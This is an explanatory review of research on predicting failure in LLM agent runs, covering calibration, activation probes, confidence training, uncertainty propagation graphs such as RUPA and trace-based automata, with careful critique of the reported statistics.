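On HLE, ECE fell from 0.656 for stated confidence to 0.031 for HTC, the largest drop in the table. AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644.

The paper doesn't report how often the agent succeeded on HLE, but its other scores suggest a rate of about 10%. If a forecast is too high and varies little between runs, its Brier score is roughly the square of the average gap plus p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. The last-step probability had a Brier score of 0.561 and a gap of 0.686, so p(1 − p) is roughly 0.561 − 0.686² = 0.090, which makes p about 0.1.

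A constant forecast of 10% would then have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.090. The reduced version of HTC also scored 0.090, and the full version did slightly worse, at 0.098. So on HLE, HTC was about as accurate as predicting the agent's overall success rate for every run.

This also explains why rescaling did so badly there. In its usual form, temperature scaling can lower an overconfident forecast only as far as 0.5. If 10% of runs succeed, a gap of about 0.4 remains, close to the reported 0.436. HTC's constant b can lower all its forecasts to the right level.

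A transfer test separates the two effects more directly. The researchers fitted HTC to runs on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to HLE without training it on any HLE outcomes. The AUROC was 0.645, nearly the same as after training on HLE, but the ECE was 0.504. Training on HLE outcomes therefore improved the level of the forecasts but added almost nothing to their order.

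Knowing the level is useful, but an operator can estimate the failure rate by checking a sample of past runs, without computing any features.

### Transfer to GAIA

For a harder test of transfer, the researchers fitted one general calibrator to the seven benchmarks other than GAIA together, then applied it to GAIA. They compared it with a version of HTC trained on GAIA runs.

| Forecast on GAIA | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
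|---|---|---|---|
| Last-step probability | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.607 |
| HTC trained on GAIA, reduced | 0.142 | 0.233 | 0.686 |
| General calibrator, reduced | 0.118 | 0.245 | 0.647 |

The general calibrator had the lowest ECE, a good result for a method trained without GAIA runs. However, it ranked runs less well than the version trained on GAIA and had a worse Brier score. Its score of 0.245 is only slightly better than the 0.25 that a forecast of 0.5 for every run gets on any benchmark. With only 165 tasks, the 0.024 difference in ECE is also weak evidence of better calibration.

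Mixing benchmarks can make a model look better at ranking runs than it is. Some benchmarks are much easier than others, so the model can rank many pairs of runs correctly by identifying which benchmark each run came from. The 48 features reached an AUROC of 0.843 on runs from all seven training benchmarks together, but only 0.617 to 0.788 on each benchmark separately. The five features for the size of the run alone reached 0.783 on the mixture.

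### Reading the model's activations

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, from which it ultimately calculates token probabilities. The activations may contain information about success that is missing from the probabilities. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, September 2026) tested two ways to use activations.

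Latent Trajectory Dynamics uses 28 features to summarise how far and in what direction the activations move between points in the run, such as the end of the reasoning and the end of the action. The Action Representation Probe uses the activations themselves. It averages the final-layer activations from the end of each action over the run, compresses the result to 64 numbers and feeds those to a logistic model. It leaves out the command that submits the answer, which could otherwise serve as a shortcut.

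The agents ran shell commands, queried databases or wrote Python functions, with at most ten turns per task. Programs checked the results, which avoids the errors of a model judge. The three models were small, older open-weight coding models. Mammen and colleagues fitted HTC to the same runs, with these AUROC values:

| Model | Task | Runs that succeeded | HTC | Latent Trajectory Dynamics | Action Representation Probe |
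|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Shell | 33.5% | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Database | 71.3% | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Python | 51.0% | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Shell | 30.3% | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Database | 67.4% | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Python | 47.3% | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
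| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Shell | 22.5% | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Database | 50.0% | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Python | 35.6% | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

In each of the nine settings, one of the two activation methods had both the best AUROC and the best Brier score. It was usually the probe, which ranked runs best in eight settings, while Latent Trajectory Dynamics did worse than HTC in four. The shell results come from at most 200 tasks per model, and the paper gives no confidence intervals.

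Ranking by ECE would have favored different methods. Those that use only token probabilities had the lowest ECE in six of the nine settings. For DeepSeek on shell tasks, a forecast based on the average token probability had an ECE of 0.006, but its AUROC was 0.482, slightly worse than guessing. Its Brier score of 0.175 was almost exactly what a constant forecast of 22.5% would get. HTC had a worse Brier score than a constant forecast in one setting, the 7B model on shell tasks (0.221 versus 0.211).

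The better ranking requires deeper access to the model. HTC needs token probabilities, which Anthropic's interface for Claude did not provide when Zhang and colleagues wrote their paper. The probe needs activations, so an operator must run the model's weights or control the server that runs them. Both methods also need at least a few hundred runs with known outcomes.

Neither study tested warnings during a run. HTC uses the last step and the run's final length, and the probe averages over all actions, so the reported scores show whether to trust a finished run. Both calculations take milliseconds or less, and the researchers suggest applying them to unfinished runs.

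### Training an agent to forecast its own outcome

Stated confidence needs no such access, but it's often wrong. Hathidara (October 2026) used reinforcement learning to improve it in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* After each action in ALFWorld, the agent also wrote a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the whole run would succeed.

During training, the agent tried each task six times. Every step in an attempt then received a reward for its stated confidence c:

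r = 1 − (c − Y)²

Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

E[r] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The average score for confidence is highest when the agent's stated confidence, c, equals its true chance of success, p. If the true chance is 0.2, an agent that reports 0.7 scores 0.59 on average, while one that reports 0.2 scores 0.84. The training method scored each attempt on both task success and the accuracy of the stated confidence, compared it with the average of its group of six, and strengthened the behaviour that did better.

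Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024, with four variants of this reward and tested it on 128 new tasks. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed at about 20%. In a control that rewarded only task success and correctly formatted confidence, ECE was 0.43.

Again, much of the improvement came from learning the failure rate. The average stated confidence fell from 0.475 before training to between 0.08 and 0.16 afterwards. Successful attempts were short, so they made up only 5.7% of the steps in the untrained agent's runs. Always forecasting 5.7% would have given a Brier score of 0.054 on those steps, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. Hathidara points out this problem and relies on ranking for evidence that the agent learned more than the failure rate.

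Ranking in the first three steps improved, with AUROC rising from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, compared with 0.708 for the control. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

Training also changed how well token probabilities predicted success. In separate experiments on recorded runs, entropy over the next token was a better predictor than stated confidence before training, with an AUROC of 0.667 against 0.578 on TextWorld, a set of text adventure games. After training, the AUROC for stated confidence rose to 0.722 and the AUROC for entropy fell to 0.399, because the model had become most certain on steps that led to failure. A detector built on token probabilities may therefore stop working when a developer retrains the model.

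### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A good AUROC shows that an agent's confidence tends to be higher in successful runs, but not why. It may be higher because the task is easy, because this particular attempt is going well, or because of how far the run has progressed. Suppose an agent tries an easy task five times and succeeds four times, then tries a hard task five times and succeeds once. If its confidence is always 0.8 on the easy task and 0.2 on the hard one, its AUROC over all ten attempts is 0.8, even though its confidence does not distinguish successful from failed attempts at the same task.

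Hathidara separates these explanations by changing which steps the AUROC compares:

| Comparison | What can produce a good score |
|---|---|
| Any successful step with any failed step | Task difficulty, depth in the run, or foresight about the attempt |
| Each task's average confidence with that of other tasks | Task difficulty |
| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Depth or foresight |
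| Successful and failed attempts at the same task and step number | Foresight |

Here a "successful step" is any step from an attempt that eventually succeeded, even if the step itself was a mistake.

Step count alone strongly predicted failure over whole runs. On the trained agents' runs, a score that fell with every step had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.74 to 0.80 for the agents' stated confidence. Over the first three steps, which nearly every run contains, the same score had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. Step count therefore can't explain the improvement in early ranking.

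The ability to predict failure came mainly from recognising hard tasks. In the first three steps, the untrained agent scored 0.825 when Hathidara compared different tasks, and the trained agents scored 0.848 to 0.897, though only one of the four increases was statistically clear. When Hathidara compared attempts at the same task, the untrained agent scored 0.606 and the trained agents 0.585 to 0.661. On the tasks that allowed a direct comparison, all four trained agents scored slightly lower than the untrained agent, but none of the differences was clearly different from zero. Hathidara had chosen this comparison in advance as the main test, and no trained agent passed it. However, a task counts only if some attempts succeed and others fail, which left 7 to 13 tasks per trained agent, so the test could have missed a modest improvement.

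Training also made the agent judge difficulty earlier. In a test without random sampling, the untrained agent gave a confidence of exactly 50% at the first step of all 64 tasks and began to distinguish them only after feedback from the environment. After training, its first-step confidence had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.70 across tasks, but it was still no better than chance at distinguishing attempts at the same task.

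In TextWorld, training raised the AUROC for attempts at the same task by 0.07 over the first three steps. But the trained agent still reached only 0.506, while the control trained without the confidence reward reached 0.517. Hathidara could not establish whether that reward had caused the improvement.

HTC and the activation probe may also work partly by detecting hard tasks rather than failing attempts. Their tests used one run per task, so the results can't separate these two effects. The probe could, for example, learn which kinds of database query a model usually gets wrong.

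An operator can use a measure of task difficulty to send hard tasks to a person or a stronger model before the agent starts. The measure is much less useful for deciding whether to stop an attempt that is going wrong, or for choosing the best of five attempts at the same task, because all five would get nearly the same score.

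## Tracing uncertainty through the steps that depend on each other

A calibrator such as HTC summarises confidence over a whole run without recording which steps used which earlier results. An agent may be unsure about a search result it never uses, or sure of a payment that depends on a date it guessed. The guessed date matters far more than the unused result. Three methods try to account for these dependencies. SAUP (2024) and UProp (2025) treat the run as a sequence, while RUPA (August 2026) treats it as a graph, linking steps that seem to depend on each other.

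### Uncertainty along a sequence

SAUP is short for Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SAUP*, compute an uncertainty U_i for each of a run's N steps from the average log probability of its tokens. They multiply it by a weight W_i and take the root mean square:

U_run = √( (1/N) Σ (W_i U_i)² )

Squaring gives the worst steps extra influence. Two steps at 0.1 and 0.9 have an ordinary average of 0.5 but a root mean square of 0.64.

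The weight should be high when the agent has gone off course. A small language model measures how far the run has moved from the question and how poorly each result matches the action that produced it. A hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a series of measurements, then turns these distances into weights. Its three states are on course, moderately off course and far off course. People have to label example steps by hand to train it.

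The benefit of the weights varied. They raised AUROC from 0.629 to 0.783 with Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA, but the unweighted version did slightly better with GPT-4o on HotpotQA (0.782 against 0.778). The hand labels made little difference, since using the distances directly as weights gave an AUROC within about 0.03 of the trained version in all nine combinations of model and question set.

Despite its name, SAUP does not propagate uncertainty from one step to another. Once the weights are fixed, reordering the steps would not change the score.

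Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, model the inheritance itself. They split the uncertainty about the decision y_t at step t into two parts:

H(y_t) = H(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1}) + Σ_i I(y_t; y_i | y_{i+1}, …, y_{t−1})

The first part is the entropy that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. The second is the sum of the mutual information I between this decision and each earlier one, which is how much knowing the earlier decision reduces the uncertainty about this one.

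Suppose the refund agent reads the delivery date as September in six attempts out of ten and as August in four. It always pays when it reads September and always refuses when it reads August. Within any single attempt, the decision whether to pay looks certain, so the first part is zero. Across attempts, the decision splits 60 to 40, which is 0.97 bits of uncertainty, all of it from how the agent reads the date.

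An exact calculation would have to cover every combination of earlier decisions. UProp instead samples ten runs by default. At each step of a run, it samples ten possible decisions, and the agent carries out one of them. It estimates the inherited uncertainty from how much the rejected decisions differ in wording from the chosen one. A ten-step task therefore requires about 1,000 generated decisions across ten complete runs. A shop could do this in a test system but not with live customers, because each run could issue a real refund. The method also assumes that the same decisions always lead to the same results, which may not be true with live customers and databases.

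On operating-system tasks, UProp averaged an AUROC of 0.771 over five models, compared with 0.748 for the best simpler method, the average entropy per step. On StrategyQA, the figures were 0.628 and 0.593. On the operating-system tasks, removing the inherited part of the uncertainty lowered AUROC by 0.044 to 0.067, depending on the model.

### A run as a graph

RUPA (Relational Uncertainty Propagation for Agents) works from the trace of a single run. In *From Sequence to Structure*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) turn each event in the trace into a node. An event can be a user instruction, a piece of reasoning or an action by the agent, a tool call, or a result from the environment. RUPA then links the current step to earlier nodes, by default no more than five steps back.

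| Link | When RUPA adds it | Default strength |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | The earlier event comes immediately before the current step | 0.35 |
| Latest | The earlier event is the most recent user instruction or result | 0.75 |
| Repetition | The current step closely resembles an earlier one in wording or tool call | 0.95 |
| Progression | The current step continues an earlier one, with cues such as "next", "therefore" or "verify" | 0.65 |
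| Parallel | The current step tries another approach, with cues such as "instead" or "fallback" | 0.45 |
| Feedback | An earlier result was empty or contains a word such as "error", "failed" or "timeout" | 0.85 |
| Goal alignment | Always compares the current step with the original task | None; RUPA computes a mismatch score |

These rules rely on surface signs of dependence. They can add a progression link to a step that contains "therefore" even if the conclusion doesn't follow. If a step reuses a number from six steps earlier without saying so, they don't link the two steps. In the refund run, no result contained an error word, so RUPA would add no feedback link.

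Each node also starts with its own uncertainty. For the agent's steps, RUPA uses the entropy of the model's predictions. For results, it uses visible problems such as a failed execution, an empty response or conflicting feedback. If the model was sure of the misread date, that node would start with low uncertainty, so the graph would have little to pass on from it to later steps.

### How risk passes along the links

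The weight of the link from an earlier node i to the current step t is

w_it = ρ × r × δ^(age − 1)

Here r is the strength of the link, ρ is the reliability of its type, and age is the number of steps between the two nodes. The default δ is 0.8, so a link from three steps back keeps 64% of its weight. RUPA calculates ρ from recorded runs, without needing labels for how they ended. It gives a higher value to link types whose strength varies more relative to its average, but that strength can vary for reasons unrelated to failure.

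With the default settings, and without a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the remaining equations are

G_t = Σ w_it (P_i + Q_it) / Σ w_it

H_t = 0.7 G_t + 0.3 m_t

R_t = U_t + H_t

P_i is the risk stored at the earlier node, and Q_it is the goal mismatch, which is one minus the similarity between the current step and the task. Their weighted average G_t is the risk inherited through the graph. The momentum m_t averages the risk at all earlier steps, with more weight on recent ones. Adding the step's own uncertainty U_t gives the total risk R_t, which later steps can inherit.

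Take a step that looks safe, with an uncertainty of 0.1. It depends on a failed tool result with a risk of 0.8 and a weight of 0.6, and on a routine step with a risk of 0.1 and a weight of 0.2. With goal mismatch and momentum at zero,

G = (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.625

R = 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.625 = 0.5375

The total is more than five times the step's own uncertainty. In a real run, the momentum would increase the total further. If the run began with the tool failure and the routine step came next, the momentum at that step would be 0.4 and the total about 0.66.

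Because G is an average, only the relative weights matter. If the failed result were the only link, G would be 0.8 whatever its weight. Adding safe links also lowers G. A third link with a weight of 0.6, to a step with a risk of 0.1, would lower G from 0.625 to 0.4, although the tool result would still be a failure.

The equations also make risk grow with the length of a run. If every step has an uncertainty of 0.1 and a link only to the step before it, the total risk after each of the first four steps is 0.10, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.37. On tasks where failing runs last longer, this growth could improve the ranking even if the choice of links made no difference. Ma and colleagues did not include a step counter, which would have been a useful baseline.

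*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) criticises most earlier methods for modelling only how uncertainty spreads, although an agent can also reduce it by asking the customer or querying a database. RUPA has no link to show that a check has settled an earlier doubt. If an agent that is unsure of a date looks it up again, the new result adds a low-risk node to the average, but the old doubt stays in the average.

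### Tests with six open models

Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks τ²-bench, Terminal-Bench 2 and GAIA. In τ²-bench, the agent serves the customers of a simulated airline, shop or phone company, and another language model plays the customer. Terminal-Bench 2 contains software tasks in a command-line terminal. All six models have open weights, because the methods need token probabilities.

The comparison included entropy, sequence probability (the probability the model gave to the text it wrote), SAUP, UProp and TRACER. *TRACER* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) scores each step by the largest of four warning signs: surprising words, repetition, a mismatch between a tool call and its result, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the customer's reply. The score for the run depends only on its worst steps.

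These are the AUROC values, averaged over the three benchmarks:

| Model | Entropy | Sequence probability | SAUP | TRACER | UProp | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.559 | 0.566 | 0.595 | 0.608 | 0.588 | 0.656 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0.579 | 0.596 | 0.608 | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.645 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.711 | 0.712 | 0.761 | 0.743 | 0.721 | 0.780 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.806 | 0.818 | 0.842 | 0.823 | 0.836 | 0.861 |
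| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.492 | 0.464 | 0.520 | 0.525 | 0.567 | 0.577 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.666 | 0.685 | 0.670 | 0.694 | 0.669 | 0.718 |

RUPA had the best average for every model, but its lead over the next method was only 0.010 to 0.048. For MiniMax-M2.7, AUROC rose from 0.694 to 0.718, which means RUPA would correctly order about 24 more of every 1,000 pairs of one failed and one successful run. The choice of model made a much larger difference than the choice of method.

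On the separate benchmarks, RUPA was best in 14 of the 18 combinations. The clearest exception was GPT-OSS-120B on τ²-bench, where UProp scored 0.716 and RUPA 0.577. On Terminal-Bench 2, RUPA's AUROC for the same model was 0.500, no better than guessing, but its F1 score was 0.902. F1 combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, so it can be high simply because most runs fail. In a related test, GPT-OSS-120B solved about 8% of these tasks when it chose its actions at random from several samples. At that failure rate, raising an alarm on every run would give an F1 score of about 0.96.

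The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 165 tasks, as in the GAIA tests described earlier, an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.04. Comparing methods on the same runs is more precise than that. A lead with all six models is unlikely to be pure luck, but any one of these small gaps could be due to chance.

The baselines may also have been weaker than they could be. Ma and colleagues wrote their own versions of SAUP and UProp because they found no official code. They gave repeated-sampling baselines three samples per question, while UProp's default is ten runs with ten samples at each step.

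Tayebati and colleagues found that TRACER beat SAUP by an average of 0.16 in their own tests on τ²-bench. In another team's RUPA tests on the same benchmark, which used other models and a rewritten SAUP, the two methods were level on average.

### What the links contribute

To see which parts of RUPA mattered, Ma and colleagues removed them one at a time with MiniMax-M2.7:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
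| Full RUPA | 0.718 |
| Half of the links removed | 0.705 |
| No passing of risk between nodes | 0.689 |
| Random links | 0.681 |
| No graph | 0.678 |

Linking steps at random should still let risk build up over a long run, but it did hardly better than using no graph. Which steps RUPA connects therefore seems to matter, though the gain from connecting the right ones is only about 0.04. Without the graph, RUPA would have ranked runs less well than TRACER.

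Another test grouped MiniMax-M2.7's GAIA runs with similar entropy, so entropy could do little to distinguish runs within a group. In the group with the lowest entropy, where the model seemed surest, RUPA still reached an AUROC of about 0.85. This is the best evidence that the graph can be used to find failures that can't be detected from the model's confidence, although it comes from one model on part of one benchmark.

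Ma and colleagues also cut runs short and scored only the beginning. On GAIA and Terminal-Bench 2 with MiniMax-M2.7, RUPA ranked these unfinished runs better than the other methods, and its advantage was largest when the scored part was a small or moderate share of the run. Some of the cuts were at a fixed percentage of the final length, which is unknown while a run is in progress, so the cuts after a fixed number of steps are closer to real use.

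### Choosing the safer action

A risk score can also guide the agent while it works. In this test, the agent generated several candidate actions at each step and took the one with the lowest risk. The table gives the share of tasks solved. "Best other method" means the best of entropy, SAUP and TRACER.

| Model and benchmark | Random choice | Best other method | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, Terminal-Bench 2 | 10.5% | 15.0% | 21.3% |
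| Qwen3.5-27B, GAIA | 26.1% | 28.2% | 29.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Terminal-Bench 2 | 12.2% | 14.9% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, GAIA | 17.5% | 22.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Terminal-Bench 2 | 7.9% | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GAIA | 12.7% | 18.8% | 24.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, Terminal-Bench 2 | 22.5% | 25.9% | 27.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, GAIA | 28.4% | 31.6% | 33.9% |

RUPA solved the most tasks in all eight settings, and some of the gains were large compared with its small lead in AUROC. With GPT-OSS-120B on Terminal-Bench 2, the success rate more than doubled even though RUPA did not distinguish that model's failed runs from its successful ones.

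These results can both be true because choosing an action is a different problem from ranking runs. All the candidates at one step share the same history and therefore the same momentum, so their scores can differ only through their own uncertainty, their links and their match with the task. A candidate that repeats a failed command inherits more risk than one that builds on a sound result, however hard the task is overall. The drawback is that the agent has to generate several actions for every one it carries out.

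### A signal that ranked runs backwards

Before building RUPA, Ma and colleagues tested two simpler signals with Qwen3.5-27B on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench. They describe all the results as close to random guessing, but the figures for sequence probability are far from it:

| Tasks | Random score | Sequence probability | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.441 | 0.205 | 0.485 |
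| Retail | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.523 |

An AUROC of 0.205 means that in about 80% of pairs of one failed and one successful run, the failed run had the higher confidence. Reversing the score would give 0.795, which is better than RUPA's 0.677 for the same model on τ²-bench as a whole. Chance is unlikely to explain this result. The airline set has 50 tasks, and with one run per task and half the runs failing, a random score would give an AUROC between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of tests. The retail result, on 115 tasks, is also too low to come from random guessing.

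The paper does not investigate the cause, which could be length. If the agent gives up early when it fails and makes several more calls when it succeeds, the extra text will make its successes look less confident. A sign error in the calculation would produce the same pattern. The same signal with the same model scored 0.547 on τ²-bench in the main tests, and Ma and colleagues do not explain the difference.

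Other tests on τ²-bench suggest that such a strong reversal is unusual. With GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 on the retail and telecom tasks, Oh and colleagues found AUROC values between 0.469 and 0.645 for the average token log probability. But Tayebati and colleagues found another clear reversal with stated confidence on the airline tasks, where its AUROC was 0.290 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.663 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An operator therefore has to check the direction of a confidence signal for each model and task before relying on it, and test any reversed score on new runs.

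A high probability may only mean that the text was predictable. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, try to remove that effect by comparing two versions of the model, one from before reinforcement learning and one from after it:

A = β log(π_trained / π_reference)

Each π is the probability that one version gives to the same token, and β is a constant. Suppose the trained model gives a token a probability of 0.6. The score is positive if the reference model gave it 0.2, because training made the token more likely, and negative if the reference model gave it 0.9, even though the trained model's confidence is the same. The paper reports that this method predicts failures better than confidence measures do, and it doesn't need a graph. However, the researchers chose the best way of combining token scores for each task, and the method needs both versions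 of the model, while most developers don't release both.

### Repetition in failed runs

Ma and colleagues also justify the graph with an analysis of failed runs. They found the riskiest step in each run and measured how much it repeated earlier steps and how little progress it made. Repetition scores averaged 0.981 and stagnation scores 0.883. They conclude that failures are associated with repetition and stagnation.

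The analysis contains no successful runs, so it can't support that conclusion. An agent that fixes a program may run the same test after every change, and its successful runs could score just as high. The result may also depend on how the steps were chosen. If the risk score already counts repetition, the riskiest step in any run will tend to be repetitive. The random-links test includes both successful and failed runs, and it supports the graph as a whole. But it doesn't isolate repetition, which can also be measured from the order of actions alone.

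TRACER's early-warning results also lack a figure for successful runs. In Tayebati and colleagues' tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the telecom tasks, TRACER crossed its alarm threshold within the first 20% of the run in 97.4% of failed runs, but an alarm that went off at the first step of every run would score 100% on this measure.

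## Predicting failure from the order of actions

Ma and colleagues found a lot of repetition in failed runs but did not check whether successful runs repeat themselves less. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) compared successful and failed runs in nine sets of labelled traces. Their method uses the order of an agent's actions and a few simple measurements, such as message length. It does not use the model's uncertainty, as the graph in RUPA does, and it does not test whether anything in the run is true.

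### From a trace to a small machine

The method first replaces every message in a trace with a symbol for its type. If the message calls a tool, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise, rules look for an action label or a command, and if they find neither, the symbol records who wrote the message and the kind of content. For SWE-agent, a coding agent that fixes reported bugs, the researchers sorted 175 commands into seven groups, including search, edit, execute and submit. Combining these groups with the kind of message gave 24 symbols. The symbols leave out a command's arguments, so a search for the right function and a search for a misspelt one both become "search".

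A short run might then read

user → search → edit → search → execute

The method next builds a finite-state machine, which is a set of states and a list of the moves allowed between them. At first, every distinct beginning of a run gets its own state, so the two searches above are separate states, one reached after "user" and the other after "edit". The method then merges all states that have the same last action. Both searches become one state, and the path search → edit → search becomes a loop. The method also drops any move that occurs only once in all the traces, unless it is the only way out of its state. The finished machine has one state for each action type plus a starting state, or five in this example.

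Across twelve datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states. They allow some sequences that no agent produced, such as user → search → execute, so they can follow new runs. They still depend on order, since they rejected at least 99.9% of real runs after the researchers shuffled the actions. But whether a machine could follow a run did not help predict the run's outcome (AUROC about 0.50), because failing agents mostly make the same kinds of moves as successful ones.

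### How surprise is computed

The machine can also show how unusual each move is. Let C(q, a) be the number of times action a followed state q in past runs, and let |A| be the number of action types. The estimated probability of a is

P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (Σ C(q, a′) + |A|)

Add-one smoothing adds one to every count so that an unseen move doesn't get a probability of zero. The surprise of a move is −log₂ P(a | q), in bits.

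Suppose there are four action types, and past runs contain 20 moves out of the "search" state:

| Next action | Times seen | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 15 | 16/24 | 0.6 bits |
| Execute | 3 | 4/24 | 2.6 bits |
| Search | 2 | 3/24 | 3 bits |
| Submit | 0 | 1/24 | 4.6 bits |

An agent that searches again adds 3 bits of surprisal, and one that edits next adds about 0.6 bits. The average over all steps is the run's cross-entropy, which measures how unusual the whole run was.

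Each state records only the last action, so the tenth edit after a search is no more surprising than the first. The actions of an agent stuck in a common loop can therefore have very low surprise. Surprise also measures how rare behaviour is, not whether it is wrong. In the SWE-agent traces, 84.3% of runs fail, so typical behaviour mostly comes from failing runs. A classifier has to learn from labelled outcomes how surprise relates to failure.

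One way to use the labels is to build a table of probabilities from successful runs and another from failed ones, then compare how unlikely a new run is under each. Cho and colleagues prove that this comparison is the best possible test if each action depends only on the one before it. On SWE-agent, however, a score of this kind had an AUROC of only 0.626, compared with 0.659 for the length of the run alone.

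### Results on nine sets of runs

The full method does much better because it uses more information. For each state, it measures how often the run visited that state, how long the messages were and how often they contained errors. It also measures changes during the run and the average and highest surprise. The researchers trained a classifier made of 200 small decision trees on 80% of the runs and tested it on the rest.

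| Task set | Kind of work | Runs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench telecom | Customer service | 1,824 | 0.941 |
| WebArena | Websites | 8,337 | 0.903 |
| ATBench | Safety tests | 1,000 | 0.894 |
| AgentNet | Desktop programs | 5,000 | 0.890 |
| τ²-bench airline | Customer service | 800 | 0.864 |
| SWE-agent | Coding | 2,000 | 0.799 |
| τ²-bench retail | Customer service | 1,824 | 0.779 |
| OSWorld | Desktop programs | 2,166 | 0.774 |
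| SWE-smith | Coding, synthetic tasks | 500 | 0.703 |

On ATBench, the classifier predicted whether a run was safe, not whether it succeeded.

The machine itself contributes less to these figures than it appears to in the table. A small neural network given only the frequency of each action type, the run's length and the entropy of its actions reached an AUROC of 0.962 on the telecom tasks, and adding features from the machine raised it to 0.969. Across seven task sets, those features raised the network's AUROC by 0.007 to 0.053. Some of that gain may come from message lengths and error rates, which don't measure the order of actions.

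The classifier may also recognise hard tasks, as Hathidara's agents did. The airline set has 800 runs of 50 tasks, or 16 per task. A random split puts runs of nearly every task in both the training and test data, so the classifier can learn which combinations of tools belong to tasks that usually fail.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether their features were just a proxy for run length. On SWE-agent, structural features had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.659 for length alone, so structure adds information. Adding length to the structural features changed nothing, but the paper's correlation analysis shows that several of them rise and fall with length, so the 0.790 may already include most of what length can contribute.

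### Half a run, and another model's runs

With only the first half of each SWE-agent run, a simpler classifier had an average AUROC of 0.722, compared with 0.784 for whole runs. Since guessing scores 0.5, the first half gave 78% of the improvement over guessing that whole runs gave. The paper reports 92%, which is the ratio of the two AUROC scores. As in some of the RUPA tests, finding the halfway point requires knowing the run's final length, which an operator can't know during a live run. On SWE-smith, the features from half a run scored 0.681, barely more than the 0.668 for simple statistics such as length.

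To test transfer between models, the researchers used τ²-bench runs from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all from 2025. They trained a classifier on one model's runs and tested it on another's. The average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.877 when the training and test runs came from the same model.

| Tasks | Same model | Different model | Range for different models |
|---|---|---|---|
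| Telecom | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Airline | 0.926 | 0.773 | 0.56–0.92 |
| Retail | 0.749 | 0.681 | 0.54–0.79 |

A phone company that switched its agent to another model could probably keep its detector for a while, but a shop that did the same would have to retrain its detector. All four models worked on the same tasks, so the detector may again transfer partly because it has learned which tasks are hard.

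Cho and colleagues argue that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the possible paths more than the model does. In a better test of this than their four-model result, a machine built from one model's runs could follow 96% to 99% of another model's steps on average. They also point out that a single machine built from all four models' runs can follow every model perfectly, but this is weak evidence because runs from each model were used to build it.

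### Loops that point in opposite directions

Repetition predicts failure on some tasks and success on others. Cho and colleagues counted how often a run returned to an earlier state. In this table, an AUROC below 0.5 means that successful runs returned to earlier states more than failed ones did.

| Task set | Loops per successful run | Loops per failed run | AUROC as a sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
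| SWE-agent | 25.3 | 54.8 | 0.665 |
| SWE-smith | 43.6 | 60.7 | 0.654 |
| τ²-bench airline | 17.1 | 21.5 | 0.664 |
| τ²-bench retail | 20.3 | 21.0 | 0.537 |
| AgentNet | 28.1 | 21.0 | 0.314 |
| WebArena | 9.9 | 6.4 | 0.289 |

Failed SWE-agent runs contained 2.17 times as many loops as successful ones. On WebArena, where the agent works on websites such as shops and forums, successful runs contained about 1.5 times as many loops as failed ones. Using loops to predict success on WebArena would give an AUROC of 0.711, which is higher than using them to predict failure on SWE-agent. A loop alarm tuned on coding runs would mostly flag successful web runs.

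The loop count is closely tied to run length because, with only about two dozen action types, almost every step in a long run returns to a type the agent has already used. On SWE-agent, failed runs had 29.5 more loops than successful ones and were also about 29 steps longer. The reversal may therefore mean that failing coding agents keep going while failing web agents stop early. Cho and colleagues suggest that the extra loops on WebArena come from useful exploration, but they didn't test this.

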